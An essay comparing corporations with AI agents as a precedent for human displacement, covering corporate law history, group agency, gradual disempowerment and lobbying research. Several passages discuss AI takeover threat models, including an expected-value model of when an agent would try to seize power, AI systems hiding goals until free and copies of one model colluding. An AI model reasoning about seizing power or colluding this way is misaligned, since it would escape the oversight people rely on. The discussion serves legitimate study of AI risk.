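# Competing corporations as a precedent for or against human displacement by AI

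## What corporations are and what it would mean for AI to displace humans

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its members, able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Almost all large businesses and many small ones are corporations. Corporations are not human, the largest command more money and expertise than nearly any individual, and they have competed for centuries in pursuit of goals, chiefly profit, that often differ from what the public wants. People have nonetheless largely continued to run the world. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what this implies for AI. Some expect AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and act in the world with little human direction, to compete in the same markets before long. Perhaps people can live alongside these agents without losing their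 place, as they have with corporations, or perhaps corporations left people in place for reasons that would not apply to AI.

### The corporate form

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons simply because they are human. Corporations are the most common non-human legal persons, but *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) also lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) finds that business corporations across market economies share five features: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

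Legal personality means that a company, not its shareholders, owns its property. If one of a bakery company's ten equal shareholders runs up gambling debts, her creditors can pursue her shares but cannot seize a tenth of the ovens. She cannot withdraw a tenth herself either, so her debts do not break up the business. Limited liability protects the shareholders. If the bakery cannot pay for its flour, the miller can pursue the ovens but not the shareholders' houses. A shareholder can lose only what she has invested or promised to invest, so she can hold small stakes in many companies without watching any of them closely.

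Shares can also change hands without disturbing the company's contracts, so the company has no natural lifespan, though it can still end through bankruptcy or merger. Lawyers call this perpetual succession. In his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, William Blackstone compared a corporation to the Thames, which remains the same river though its water changes every instant.

Shareholders supply capital, receive the profits, elect the board of directors and vote on major transactions, but on little else. The directors hire and monitor the senior managers and approve large decisions, while the managers propose business decisions and carry them out. Employees do most of the work under contract and usually have no vote, although German law gives them seats on some boards. This division of roles creates what economists call an agency problem, a gap between what an owner or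 employer wants and what the person acting for them does. Managers may serve themselves at the shareholders' expense, and shareholders may take risks with their creditors' money. Armour and colleagues interpret most of corporate law as a response to such conflicts.

The corporation is older than modern industry. In medieval England the Crown granted charters that created bodies distinct from their members, and towards the end of the sixteenth century it extended the practice to commerce, according to the Insolvency Service's *Part 2 History of Companies in the British isles* (2011). Chartered trading companies such as the East India Company, which later governed territory, date from around this time. Promoters who could not afford a charter formed partnerships that resembled companies, until the Bubble Act of 1720 outlawed them. Parliament repealed that Act in 1825. In the United States a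 business at first needed a special act of its state legislature to incorporate, but general statutes later made incorporation a routine administrative matter, as *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* explains. New York's statute of 1811, by common account the first, covered only makers of textiles, glass, metal and paints. Trade disputes had disrupted imports of these goods from England, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026) recounts. Britain opened incorporation by registration in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855. Under *The Joint Stock Companies Act, 1856*, any seven people could form a company for a lawful purpose other than banking or insurance by signing a memorandum and registering it. Limited liability came later in some places, such as California, where shareholders were personally liable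 for company debts until 1931.

### In what sense a corporation acts

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List thinks that "Microsoft wants higher profits" is more than shorthand for what the company's managers and shareholders want. He counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the two together. Economists cannot make sense of what firms do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, which List takes as a provisional reason to think that firms really have them.

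A company also has its own way of reaching decisions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Peter French called this the internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and rules that turn the acts of individuals into an act of the company. Such rules can produce decisions that no member agrees with. Suppose a company will open a factory only if demand is sufficient, the site is safe and the loan is affordable, and three directors vote on each condition separately. The first director doubts the demand, the second doubts the site, the third doubts the loan, and each accepts the other two conditions. All three would vote against the factory, but every condition passes by two votes to one, so under the company's rule the factory goes ahead. Real directors would probably notice and change the rule. List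 argues, with support from formal results, that a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members' attitudes and still fail to match them issue by issue.

A corporation's members are also replaceable. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, gives the example of Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. That would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been one agent. A company can also cause harm for which no individual is held fully responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. List calls such cases responsibility gaps and thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could close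 them.

Yet humans did all of these things. Directors cast the votes on the imaginary factory, and Apple's senior people removed Jobs. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued against French that actions always originate in a corporation's members and that the corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. List rejects that conclusion but grants that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, likewise requires that members intentionally acquiesce, even if not always voluntarily.

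These philosophers' point of agreement matters more to a comparison with AI than their dispute does. List observes that people constitute a corporation but typically only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and putting it into operation. Once running, the system may need little or no human input. Chesterman makes a related argument against extending corporate personhood to AI. People can trace a company's decisions back to human agents and shareholders, he argues, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no legal system has yet given an AI legal personhood, so for now the law ties an AI agent's actions to some existing legal person. That would not prevent an AI-run company, meaning one where AI agents do the management and most of the work, whoever owns it. Such a company would have the usual legal form but hardly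 anyone working in it, apart from any human directors the law still required.

### Displacement without a takeover

Human displacement here means that humans lose income, resources and influence because other agents outcompete them. In most older accounts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, one system or a coalition of them seizes control, perhaps after a period of deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could be displaced without any such seizure.

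Two hypothetical freight companies use the same AI system. One requires a manager to approve every large contract, and the other lets the system sign. If the system's judgement is about as good as the manager's and far quicker, the second company answers customers first, wins more work and spends less on staff. The first must drop the approval step or shrink. As the same thing happens in hiring, purchasing and investment, people make a smaller share of decisions and receive a smaller share of income. Every AI system here does what its owner asks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

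*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies two ways in which people have kept economies and states roughly aligned with their interests. Explicit control is deliberate influence, such as voting, regulating, suing, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without them. A grocer stocks food that people want because the shop depends on their purchases, even if no campaign or law requires it. If AI agents replaced people as workers and, increasingly, as buyers, implicit alignment would fade. Explicit control would also weaken, since a strike achieves little when the employer has other labour available.

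Displacement can be relative or absolute. In relative displacement, humans stay well off but lose their share of influence. For example, a retired teacher might live comfortably on a state payment funded by AI profits while nearly all new investment goes into computing plants whose purposes no human chose. In absolute displacement, humans can no longer get what they need to live. AI-run companies might outbid households for land and electricity, so the teacher cannot heat her home even though the economy is growing fast.

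Relative displacement is the harder of the two to recognise, because prosperity can hide it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent loss of influence as an endpoint separate from extinction and from the collapse of civilisation. It applies the term only if people have lost the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise arrangements, with no realistic means of recovering it. Increased automation alone does not meet this test, because people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to take them back, much as shareholders leave a company to its managers but can replace the board.

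Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that this would happen quietly. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that speeds the process up but omit the feedback that would slow it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, since people who lose their livelihoods tend to organise. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. The outcome would depend on how much leverage people still had when the contest began.

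### What a precedent can prove

A past case is a good guide to a new one only if the new case shares the features that caused the old outcome. A wooden bridge's century of carrying carts is weak evidence that it will hold a forty-tonne lorry, since it held partly because carts are light. Corporations and AI agents are both non-human and both pursue goals, but these similarities settle little. To judge whether the precedent applies to AI, one has to know why corporations left people in place.

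In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace exposes a gap in the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from AI by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that diverge from human ones and have abilities beyond any individual's, so by the same reasoning they should end up in control of the future. Few people believe that they will. One could answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument then has to include those differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She is right, but anyone who cites corporations as a reason not to worry about AI also needs to explain what restrained corporations and why to expect the same restraint on AI.

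Corporations may also be the wrong precedent. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and that the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) groups corporations with governments as entities with superhuman capabilities whose harms human law has faced for centuries. On either account, evidence that companies have been harmless would not show that powerful organisations in general have been.

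A deeper difficulty is that history has never run the experiment without people. Companies have had human workers, human customers, human owners and a human state above them, all at the same time, so the fact that people kept their place cannot by itself reveal which of these mattered. That takes a look at how each of them works. The main candidates are:

- **Workers.** Companies have needed people to do the work, and people can strike, quit or refuse.
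- **Customers and owners.** Revenue comes in the end from human buyers, and profits and votes go to human shareholders.
- **Law and states.** A company holds its legal standing from a state that can tax, fine or dissolve it.
- **Slow selection among firms.** Competition may have weeded out companies too slowly, and copied the successful ones too imperfectly, to favour those that do without people.

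Companies depend on humans for labour, purchases, capital and legal standing, and this dependence gives humans influence over them. Slow selection also protects humans, but it gives them no influence over companies, and the protection would end if selection sped up.

Writers who draw on the corporate precedent fall into roughly three camps. The first finds it reassuring, because people have so far contained the problems caused by powerful agents with their own goals. Grace comes closest to this view. The second camp, which includes Kuipers, thinks corporations are already escaping human control. He compares humanity's prospects to those of dairy cows, which are subjugated but not extinct, though he does not consider this outcome inevitable. The third camp accepts the precedent only for as long as companies need people. Kulveit and colleagues point to companies' reliance on human labour and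 thought, while AISafety.info points to the limits of human ability, since no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute.

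## The case that corporations are a reassuring precedent

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In 2022 she published a list of gaps in the usual case for AI catastrophe and put the comparison with corporations last, because it challenges the whole argument, not just one step.

### Replacing "AI system" with "corporation"

The usual case for expecting AI to displace humans, as AI Impacts sets it out, has three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they push the world towards particular outcomes, because people want systems that can achieve the objectives they are given. Second, their goals will probably be bad for humans, since nobody knows how to specify human values precisely or how to make a trained system adopt a chosen goal. Bad goals can also be profitable for a time. For example, a system built only to maximise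 a company's revenue might earn well until it had enough influence to harm the public openly. Finally, such systems take control of the future, either quickly, through some overwhelming technology, or slowly, by gathering money and power faster than people can.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. The second step still applies because nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that the public would choose. To support the third, she adds in a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, that a corporation can give a task to the best person for it on its staff. The rewritten argument implies that corporations will take the future away from humans. Commercial companies have existed for more than four centuries without doing so, though Grace accepts that the argument identifies real problems with them.

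Parts of the original argument about AI do not apply to corporations. One reason to fear AI is that training may produce goals that nobody intended, including in a system that behaves well only until it is free to do otherwise. Nobody trains a corporation in this way. Grace concedes that a couple of pieces do not carry over, but she does not consider them integral. That seems right for the first step, which other reasons also support, but more doubtful for the second. Regulators, rivals and customers can plan around a company's pursuit of profit because everyone knows about it, but they could not plan around a goal that an AI system was hiding. Corporations are therefore better evidence about AI agents with known but imperfect goals than about deceptive ones.

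### What the argument proves

Grace has found a counterexample to the claim that being powerful, goal-directed and imperfectly aligned with human values is enough for agents to displace humans. Corporations have these features and have not displaced humans. This does not show that AI agents are safe. Similarly, the edible parasol mushroom refutes the claim that all white-gilled mushrooms are deadly, but the death cap also has white gills, so people should still identify a white-gilled mushroom before eating it.

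An argument that exempts corporations must include the reason, such as their human members, limited intelligence or limited coherence. Limited coherence is the reason most favourable to the reassuring view. Grace contrasts a utility maximiser, which ranks all outcomes and always acts to reach the highest one it can, with a looser agent that only tends to bring something about. For a wide range of goals, a maximiser has reason to want every resource in existence. A looser agent working to make Walmart profitable would plan and forecast as a capable executive does, and it would never occur to it to manipulate everybody's brains. If corporations are tolerable because they are loose agents, AI systems of the same kind might be tolerable too. Grace thinks the market may favour such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.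 But she also thinks buyers will accept more agency than is good for society when other people bear some of the harm.

One could also reject the counterexample and say that corporations are taking over, only slowly. Grace raises this answer herself in the Hear This Idea interview and adds that AI would speed the process up by giving companies much more thinking capacity to use for goals that are bad for people. She is the writer who comes closest to the reassuring camp, but she does not regard her counterarguments as decisive. When she last made a rough calculation, she put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19%, and she thought she might now go higher.

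### The objection in a later list

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, raise the corporate objection against two of the ten arguments. One is a shorter version of the 2022 case, and the objection to it is the same. The other is that AI will become so much better than people at making decisions that people will hand most decisions over to it, and so lose control of the future. This argument does not depend on AI systems having bad goals.

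Companies are more competent than individuals but have not overpowered them. AI Impacts proposes that people could handle AI systems as they handle companies, by tracking which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users. A saver cannot audit her bank, but if she hears that it has cheated other customers, she can move her money. This works only if somebody detects the cheating and another bank is more honest. If most AI systems came from a few similar models, they might share the same faults, and switching would then achieve little.

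A reader commenting on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* dismisses as unnecessary the demand to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. The explanation may be obvious, but different people find different explanations obvious. Someone who thinks human employees keep corporations safe should worry once AI replaces them, but someone who thinks competition between firms does so need not.

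*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) offers a little evidence on how the public responds. In this informal survey, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and then estimated it again. When the page also listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

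The counterarguments as a group seem to have had an effect, but the survey does not isolate the one about corporations. If the forty people who saw counterarguments divided evenly among the eleven arguments, only about seven read it. The responses were also noisy. AI Impacts found that people rated a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, among the more compelling of the eleven. In the main round, arguments about human affairs getting out of hand, such as through dangerous tools or speed, raised estimates more than arguments about bad new agents did. The corporate precedent is mainly a reply to the arguments about bad new agents, which were already less persuasive.

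### Living standards in an age of large companies

Defenders of the precedent can also point out that people have prospered as corporations spread. Since the early 1800s, the business corporation has gone from a rare privilege to the normal form of a large firm. Average world income per person rose from about $1,100 a year in 1820 to about $15,000 in 2018, after adjusting for inflation, according to the Maddison Project, which compiles historical estimates of national income. Global life expectancy at birth rose from around 29 years in 1800 to about 73 now.

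The computer scientist Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, gives a sober version of this view. He writes that people designed governments and corporations to serve them, but designed them imperfectly, and the organisations developed goals of their own. In his account, no intelligent chief executive believes that the company efficiently maximises even its shareholders' benefit, yet the world could not feed its population without such organisations. Hillis expects thinking machines to follow the same pattern "only more so". This is less comforting than it may sound, because he also thinks these organisations have outgrown people's capacity to understand and control them fully.

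It is unclear how much of the improvement corporations caused. Britain began to industrialise while the Bubble Act still restricted the formation of companies, and partnerships and family firms owned most of the early cotton mills. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from clean water, vaccines and antibiotics, which public bodies often supplied. In China, life expectancy rose from about 40 or less around 1950 to about 65 by 1980, when private corporations hardly existed. Science, schooling and cheap energy also contributed nearly everywhere.

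Even if corporations did not cause this prosperity, the precedent still supports the weaker claim that people can prosper while powerful organisations pursue profit around them. The record supports that claim well, and the argument requires nothing stronger. It is evidence mainly against absolute displacement, since average income is a poor measure of who has influence.

### Why AI agents might stay within the market

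Companies mostly make money by selling things because, for nearly all of them, trying to seize power would be a terrible investment. It may be a bad strategy for AI agents too. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who wants romance. Controlling the universe would probably help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. An AI system that wants to raise Amazon's market share might likewise sell people far more than they need without murder ever being its best strategy.

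Suppose an agent can either keep trading, which is worth *w* to it, or try to seize power, which is worth *V* if it succeeds and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, trading is the better choice whenever *w* is greater than *p* × *V*. For example, if success were worth fifty times as much as trade, the agent should keep trading unless its chance of success was above 2%. An ordinary company's chance of overthrowing a modern state is far lower than that. The dispute about AI is largely over how high *p* could rise and whether some agents would value success so highly that even a small *p* would be enough to justify an attempt.

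Grace gives a reason to think *p* would start low. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from shared knowledge, tools and trading partners, to which individual intelligence adds little. An AI system of roughly human ability would therefore gain more by selling its work to society than by building a private stock of knowledge, just as a household gains more from a job than from starting its own economy. The system's owner would probably receive the payment, so the system itself would not grow rich. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace notes that even a misaligned system would spend most of its effort on human purposes if it had to be useful to keep running. However, she thinks much more powerful systems might eventually take control if nothing else changed.

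That possibility is central to *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022), which argues that people will keep building more capable AI systems until some could overpower humanity. A reader commenting on the post objected that this assumes the rest of the world stays the same. Humans will get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to keep others in check, so the ability needed for a takeover will keep rising. The reader compared AI systems to soldiers. Just 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and weapons have improved enormously since then, yet no single soldier today could take over even a small city, because other soldiers have the same weapons. A coup needs many people to act together in secret, and plotters have little reason to trust each other's promises when they are all breaking promises to others.

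On this view, the main question is whether AI systems would collude. The soldier comparison is weakest here, because many AI agents may be copies of one model. Copies with the same goal might have nothing to gain from betraying each other, unlike soldiers in a plot, who want different things. However, copies working for different owners could still have conflicting instructions.

One of the pair conceded that their post had not dealt well with this point but raised two more worries. AI might improve too fast for society to adapt, or humans might own the whole economy on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they want. The reader was not sure that the second outcome would be worse than the present. People already deal with corporations that are cleverer than they are, and clever marketing sometimes sells them bad products, but they live far better than people did in the Stone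 Age. The reply was that the benefits might rise and then fall. Companies that compete harder for customers have so far mostly produced better goods, but beyond some point further skill in persuasion could do more harm than good. Nobody knows where that point is, and nobody can work it out from a long record of rising benefits.

A recent version of the market argument relies on property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, summarises the future Assadi has in mind. For a few decades, AI systems are better than humans at some things and worse at others, so they have to work with people and become part of the human system of property rights. Later, they do essentially all the work, while humans live on the proceeds of the land and companies they own.

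A common argument is that AI systems would continue to respect those holdings because they would want secure property themselves. A country's younger citizens could outvote and overpower everyone over eighty, but they do not confiscate old people's savings, partly because each of them would then have to worry about losing their own. This incentive is real, but it protects only those whom the powerful regard as members of the same system. European merchants respected one another's property while trading in enslaved Africans. Humans could also lose their wealth legally, through manipulative advertising, contracts they did not understand and laws that others had lobbied for.

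### Companies run by machines

*I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay in the online magazine Edge by the physicist Antony Garrett Lisi (2015), applies the corporate precedent more literally than Grace does. Lisi argues that corporations are already autonomous non-human entities with the legal rights of humans. He calls them sociopaths that have done great damage, but also a great force for good, because they compete to provide products and mostly obey the law. Human boards habitually delegate power, and he expects computers to receive more of it as they become more capable, until they run the companies and eventually the world.

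Lisi expects life under machine-run companies to be much like life now, with cheaper goods and more leisure. He argues that the first superintelligent machines will be expensive and use a great deal of electricity, so they will have to earn money, and they can earn it by catering to people better than other people do. This reassurance depends on the machines' income coming from humans, but it could come from elsewhere. Lisi himself says that the machines will be motivated to serve humans "at least for a while".

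He is much more afraid of governments, which make their own laws and compete through taxation, violence and war. He also expects a government to operate the first superintelligent machine. The Edge essay is therefore alarming about AI in general, even though it is reassuring about AI in companies.

### Learning to restrain powerful organisations

Companies behave better now than they once did, and defenders of the precedent count this improvement as support for their view. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870 and came to control most American oil refining. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court used it to break up the company in 1911. Laws on factory safety, food purity and company accounts have similar histories, in which companies did harm, the public objected and legislators eventually responded. According to AI Impacts, if the precedent held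 for AI, the world would look much like it does now, with powerful systems causing problems that people and their organisations could keep more or less under control.

Companies have also had trouble growing without limit. In the Hear This Idea interview, the host, Fin, doubts that a single company would take over the economy if there were no antitrust law, because it is hard to combine the thinking of ever more people into one coherent agent, and output tends to grow more slowly than headcount. Grace considers it an open question whether competition would produce a few enormous AI systems or many smaller ones. If AI agents coordinate better than employees do, this natural limit on size would weaken, and more would depend on antitrust law.

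The law has been slow to restrain corporations. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, forty-one years after its founding. Legislators could act that slowly because an oil company was still much the same kind of thing in 1911 as in 1870. Societies may learn to restrain AI agents as they learned to restrain companies if the agents arrive gradually and their early failures are visible and survivable. But if the agents change substantially every few months, a law written for one generation may be several generations out of date when it passes.

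## The case that corporations already escape human control

Some writers see the same slow history of regulation as a failure. They argue that corporations are already artificial agents with goals of their own, and that people restrain them too late and too little. They warn that if people could not control corporations, which act slowly and are made largely of people, they should expect to do worse with AI, which is software and acts faster.

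### Corporations as the first artificial intelligence

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener calls armies, government bureaus and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He argues that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, and can be just as deadly as one made of steel. He is alluding to the monkey's paw in a story by W. W. Jacobs, which grants a father's wish for money in the form of compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener feared that some people would use the machines of his day to increase their control over everyone else, but he did not expect those machines to take control by themselves.

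Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, applies the idea to modern states as well. States and corporations both follow a blueprint that works in very different places, regardless of who the people in them are, and he credits them with helping to make people richer and healthier than earlier generations could have imagined. They could also end the world, through war or by using up natural resources. Runciman grants that they have not yet entirely escaped their human origins and make-up, but he worries that AI could change this, especially if states, corporations and AI systems began to cooperate with one another and left people out.

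Kuipers expects corporations to subjugate humans if nothing changes, and suggests how they gain power. Competition removes companies that fail to accumulate and protect wealth, so the survivors behave as if they had a drive to survive. Their wealth can also compound for longer than any person lives. Although corporations cannot vote, they can spend money on persuading voters.

In his 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang compares this to the ambition of a technology start-up to grow exponentially until it has no competitors. He argues that the strawberry picker lacks insight, meaning the ability to step back and consider whether its course is a good idea. In his view,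 corporations lack it too, because markets do not reward the people in charge for using their own. He accepts that corporations do not operate autonomously, and he wants governments to supply the judgement that markets discourage.

Chiang also thinks technologists fear AI because they see their own companies in it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) argues in response that worries about AI did not begin in Silicon Valley. This objection weakens his explanation of the fear but not his description of companies.

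The novelist Charles Stross goes further. In a 2010 post, excerpted at length on the blog ayjay, he describes corporations as hive organisms. Workers join and leave, and while they belong they put the corporation's goals of growth, profit and avoiding pain ahead of their own. He writes that the global order now benefits these non-human entities and that people are "living in the aftermath of an alien invasion". By 2017 he was calling corporations "slow AIs", as Boing Boing (2017) reported from a talk in Leipzig. Jeremy Lent gave the most extreme version of the view that same year in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He argues that corporations "have literally taken over the world" and are well on the way to devouring both humanity and the Earth.

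These writers tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- No individual steers a large company.
- Companies steer the state.
- Companies harm people on balance.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a family firm tightly controlled by its owners might bribe ministers, and a company that nobody controls might still make excellent bicycles.

### Who steers a large company

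Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguishes owning a business from controlling it, which people once assumed went together. He argues that, in practice, whoever can choose a majority of the board controls the company, even if they own very little of it. Henry Ford and his family controlled the Ford Motor Company by owning all of it. The Van Sweringen brothers instead stacked holding companies on top of one another. Someone who owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third, controls all three but has paid for only about an eighth of the third. With a more elaborate stack, the brothers controlled eight large railways with assets of over $2 billion on an investment of less than $20 million.

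At other companies, the managers were in charge. Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* describes how the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5% of the telephone company AT&T between 1905 and 1907. He then owned four times as many shares as the next largest owner, but he still had to argue for a seat on the board. The directors owned few shares but voted the 36% of the stock held in the company's own treasury.

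Gardiner Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the separation of ownership and control famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance and found that managers controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Historians have since challenged this account. Brian Cheffins and Steven Bank's survey of the historians' work, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, accepts that ownership varied from company to company but concludes that the separation is still an appropriate reference point for American companies.

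Separating ownership from control worsens the agency problem. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a company and has it buy a $10 million jet, mainly for her own comfort. She bears $100,000 of the cost through her shares, and the other shareholders bear the rest. If each of them has only a small stake, none gains enough from watching her to justify the effort. In 1990 the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated that an American chief executive's wealth rose by only about $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained. A popular remedy was to pay managers more in shares and options, so that they would gain when shareholders did.

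O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, regards that remedy as part of the problem. He writes that executives and directors do try to restrain their companies, but often fail because stock options reward them for raising the same share price that the company exists to raise. His worry that executives have too little reason to follow their consciences is nearly the opposite of Jensen and Murphy's worry that they were too free to follow their own wishes. In both accounts, though, executives have a choice, and different pay would change what they do.

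Directors have more legal freedom than the critics suggest. Lent writes that a corporation's ultimate goal is to maximise returns for its investors. American courts have sometimes come close to saying so, for example when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Ford in 1919. But as Kuipers points out, courts normally presume that directors act in the company's best interests. A board can therefore spend money on its workers, its town or the climate as long as it can connect the spending to the shareholders' long-term benefit. He concludes that corporations commonly pursue profit single-mindedly but are not required to.

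Some individuals do steer very large companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, renamed the company in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained. The economist Paul Krugman made a similar point in reply to Stross (quoted in Futurismic, 2010). He saw greedy individuals, rather than hive minds, at work in the collapse of Lehman Brothers and AIG during the financial crisis. He said they used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often brought the company down in the process.

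The AI company Anthropic shows how far control can move from shareholders while remaining with people. It filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes the arrangement in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything but no right to profits. Another single share, also without a right to profits, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trust had four trustees at the time of the filing, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote in total, and Anthropic warns in the filing that their holders will generally be unable to affect any outcome. Means wrote in 1931 that control could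 conceivably exist without any ownership interest. The founders do own ordinary shares, but their voting power no longer depends on them, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

Eleven identifiable people, rather than public shareholders, control Anthropic. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their share of the votes, it is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Broadly similar arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with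 about 10% over the previous 45 years.

A small shareholder in such a company may reasonably feel that it has escaped her control, though the founders still control it. This makes power more unequal among people, and if the founders used their votes badly, everyone else would have little recourse. That is a serious problem, but human displacement would require the founders to lose control too.

### How far companies steer the state

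Stross offered his account to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing. In Frase's summary (*Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, 2010), corporations first gained legal personhood and then captured the democratic process through open and subtle corruption. Lent adds that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are companies.

That number is misleading because it comes from comparing companies' sales with governments' revenues, and sales make a company look larger than its contribution to the economy. A supermarket that buys a loaf for 80p and sells it for £1 has sales of £1 but has added only 20p of value. When Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman ranked countries and companies by value added in 2002, 37 of the top hundred were companies, and only two of these were in the top fifty. Size is also a poor guide to who obeys whom, since even a small state can tax a company or imprison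 its managers.

A better test is whose preferences become policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to American policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

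Support from average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted whether a proposal would succeed when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. For average citizens it was 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. A proposal supported by one in five affluent people had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one supported by four in five. Business groups had a larger effect (0.43) than groups with a mass membership (0.24). Business groups' positions also tended, if anything, to go slightly against what average citizens wanted.

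Critics have pointed out that middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same policies, which makes it hard for a statistical model to separate their influence. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the method could underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of the rich and of the middle agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. This count may understate the advantage of the rich because it treats narrow and wide disagreements alike, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public has no influence.

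This study is also hard to use as evidence about corporations because the affluent group in it consists of people, and not exceptionally rich ones. The 90th percentile meant a household income of about $146,000 in 2012. The largest coefficient therefore measures inequality between people, and only the result for interest groups bears on companies. Krugman made a related objection to Stross when he said that the worst offenders in politics were identifiable people with large personal fortunes. Musk, for example, spent more than $250 million on the American elections of 2024.

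Companies dominate lobbying in Washington. Lee Drutman's *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) estimates that large companies and their associations spend about $34 on it for every dollar that unions and public-interest groups spend. But when Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they found little relation between each side's resources and the outcome. Policy did not change on most of the issues.

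That finding is less comforting than it sounds, because an established company often wants nothing to change and can win by delaying or weakening a rule. O'Reilly's example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the planned risk warnings for doctors who prescribed its painkiller OxyContin. A company that can block one warning label has power over that decision, but it does not direct the state as a whole, and on many other decisions different companies want opposite things.

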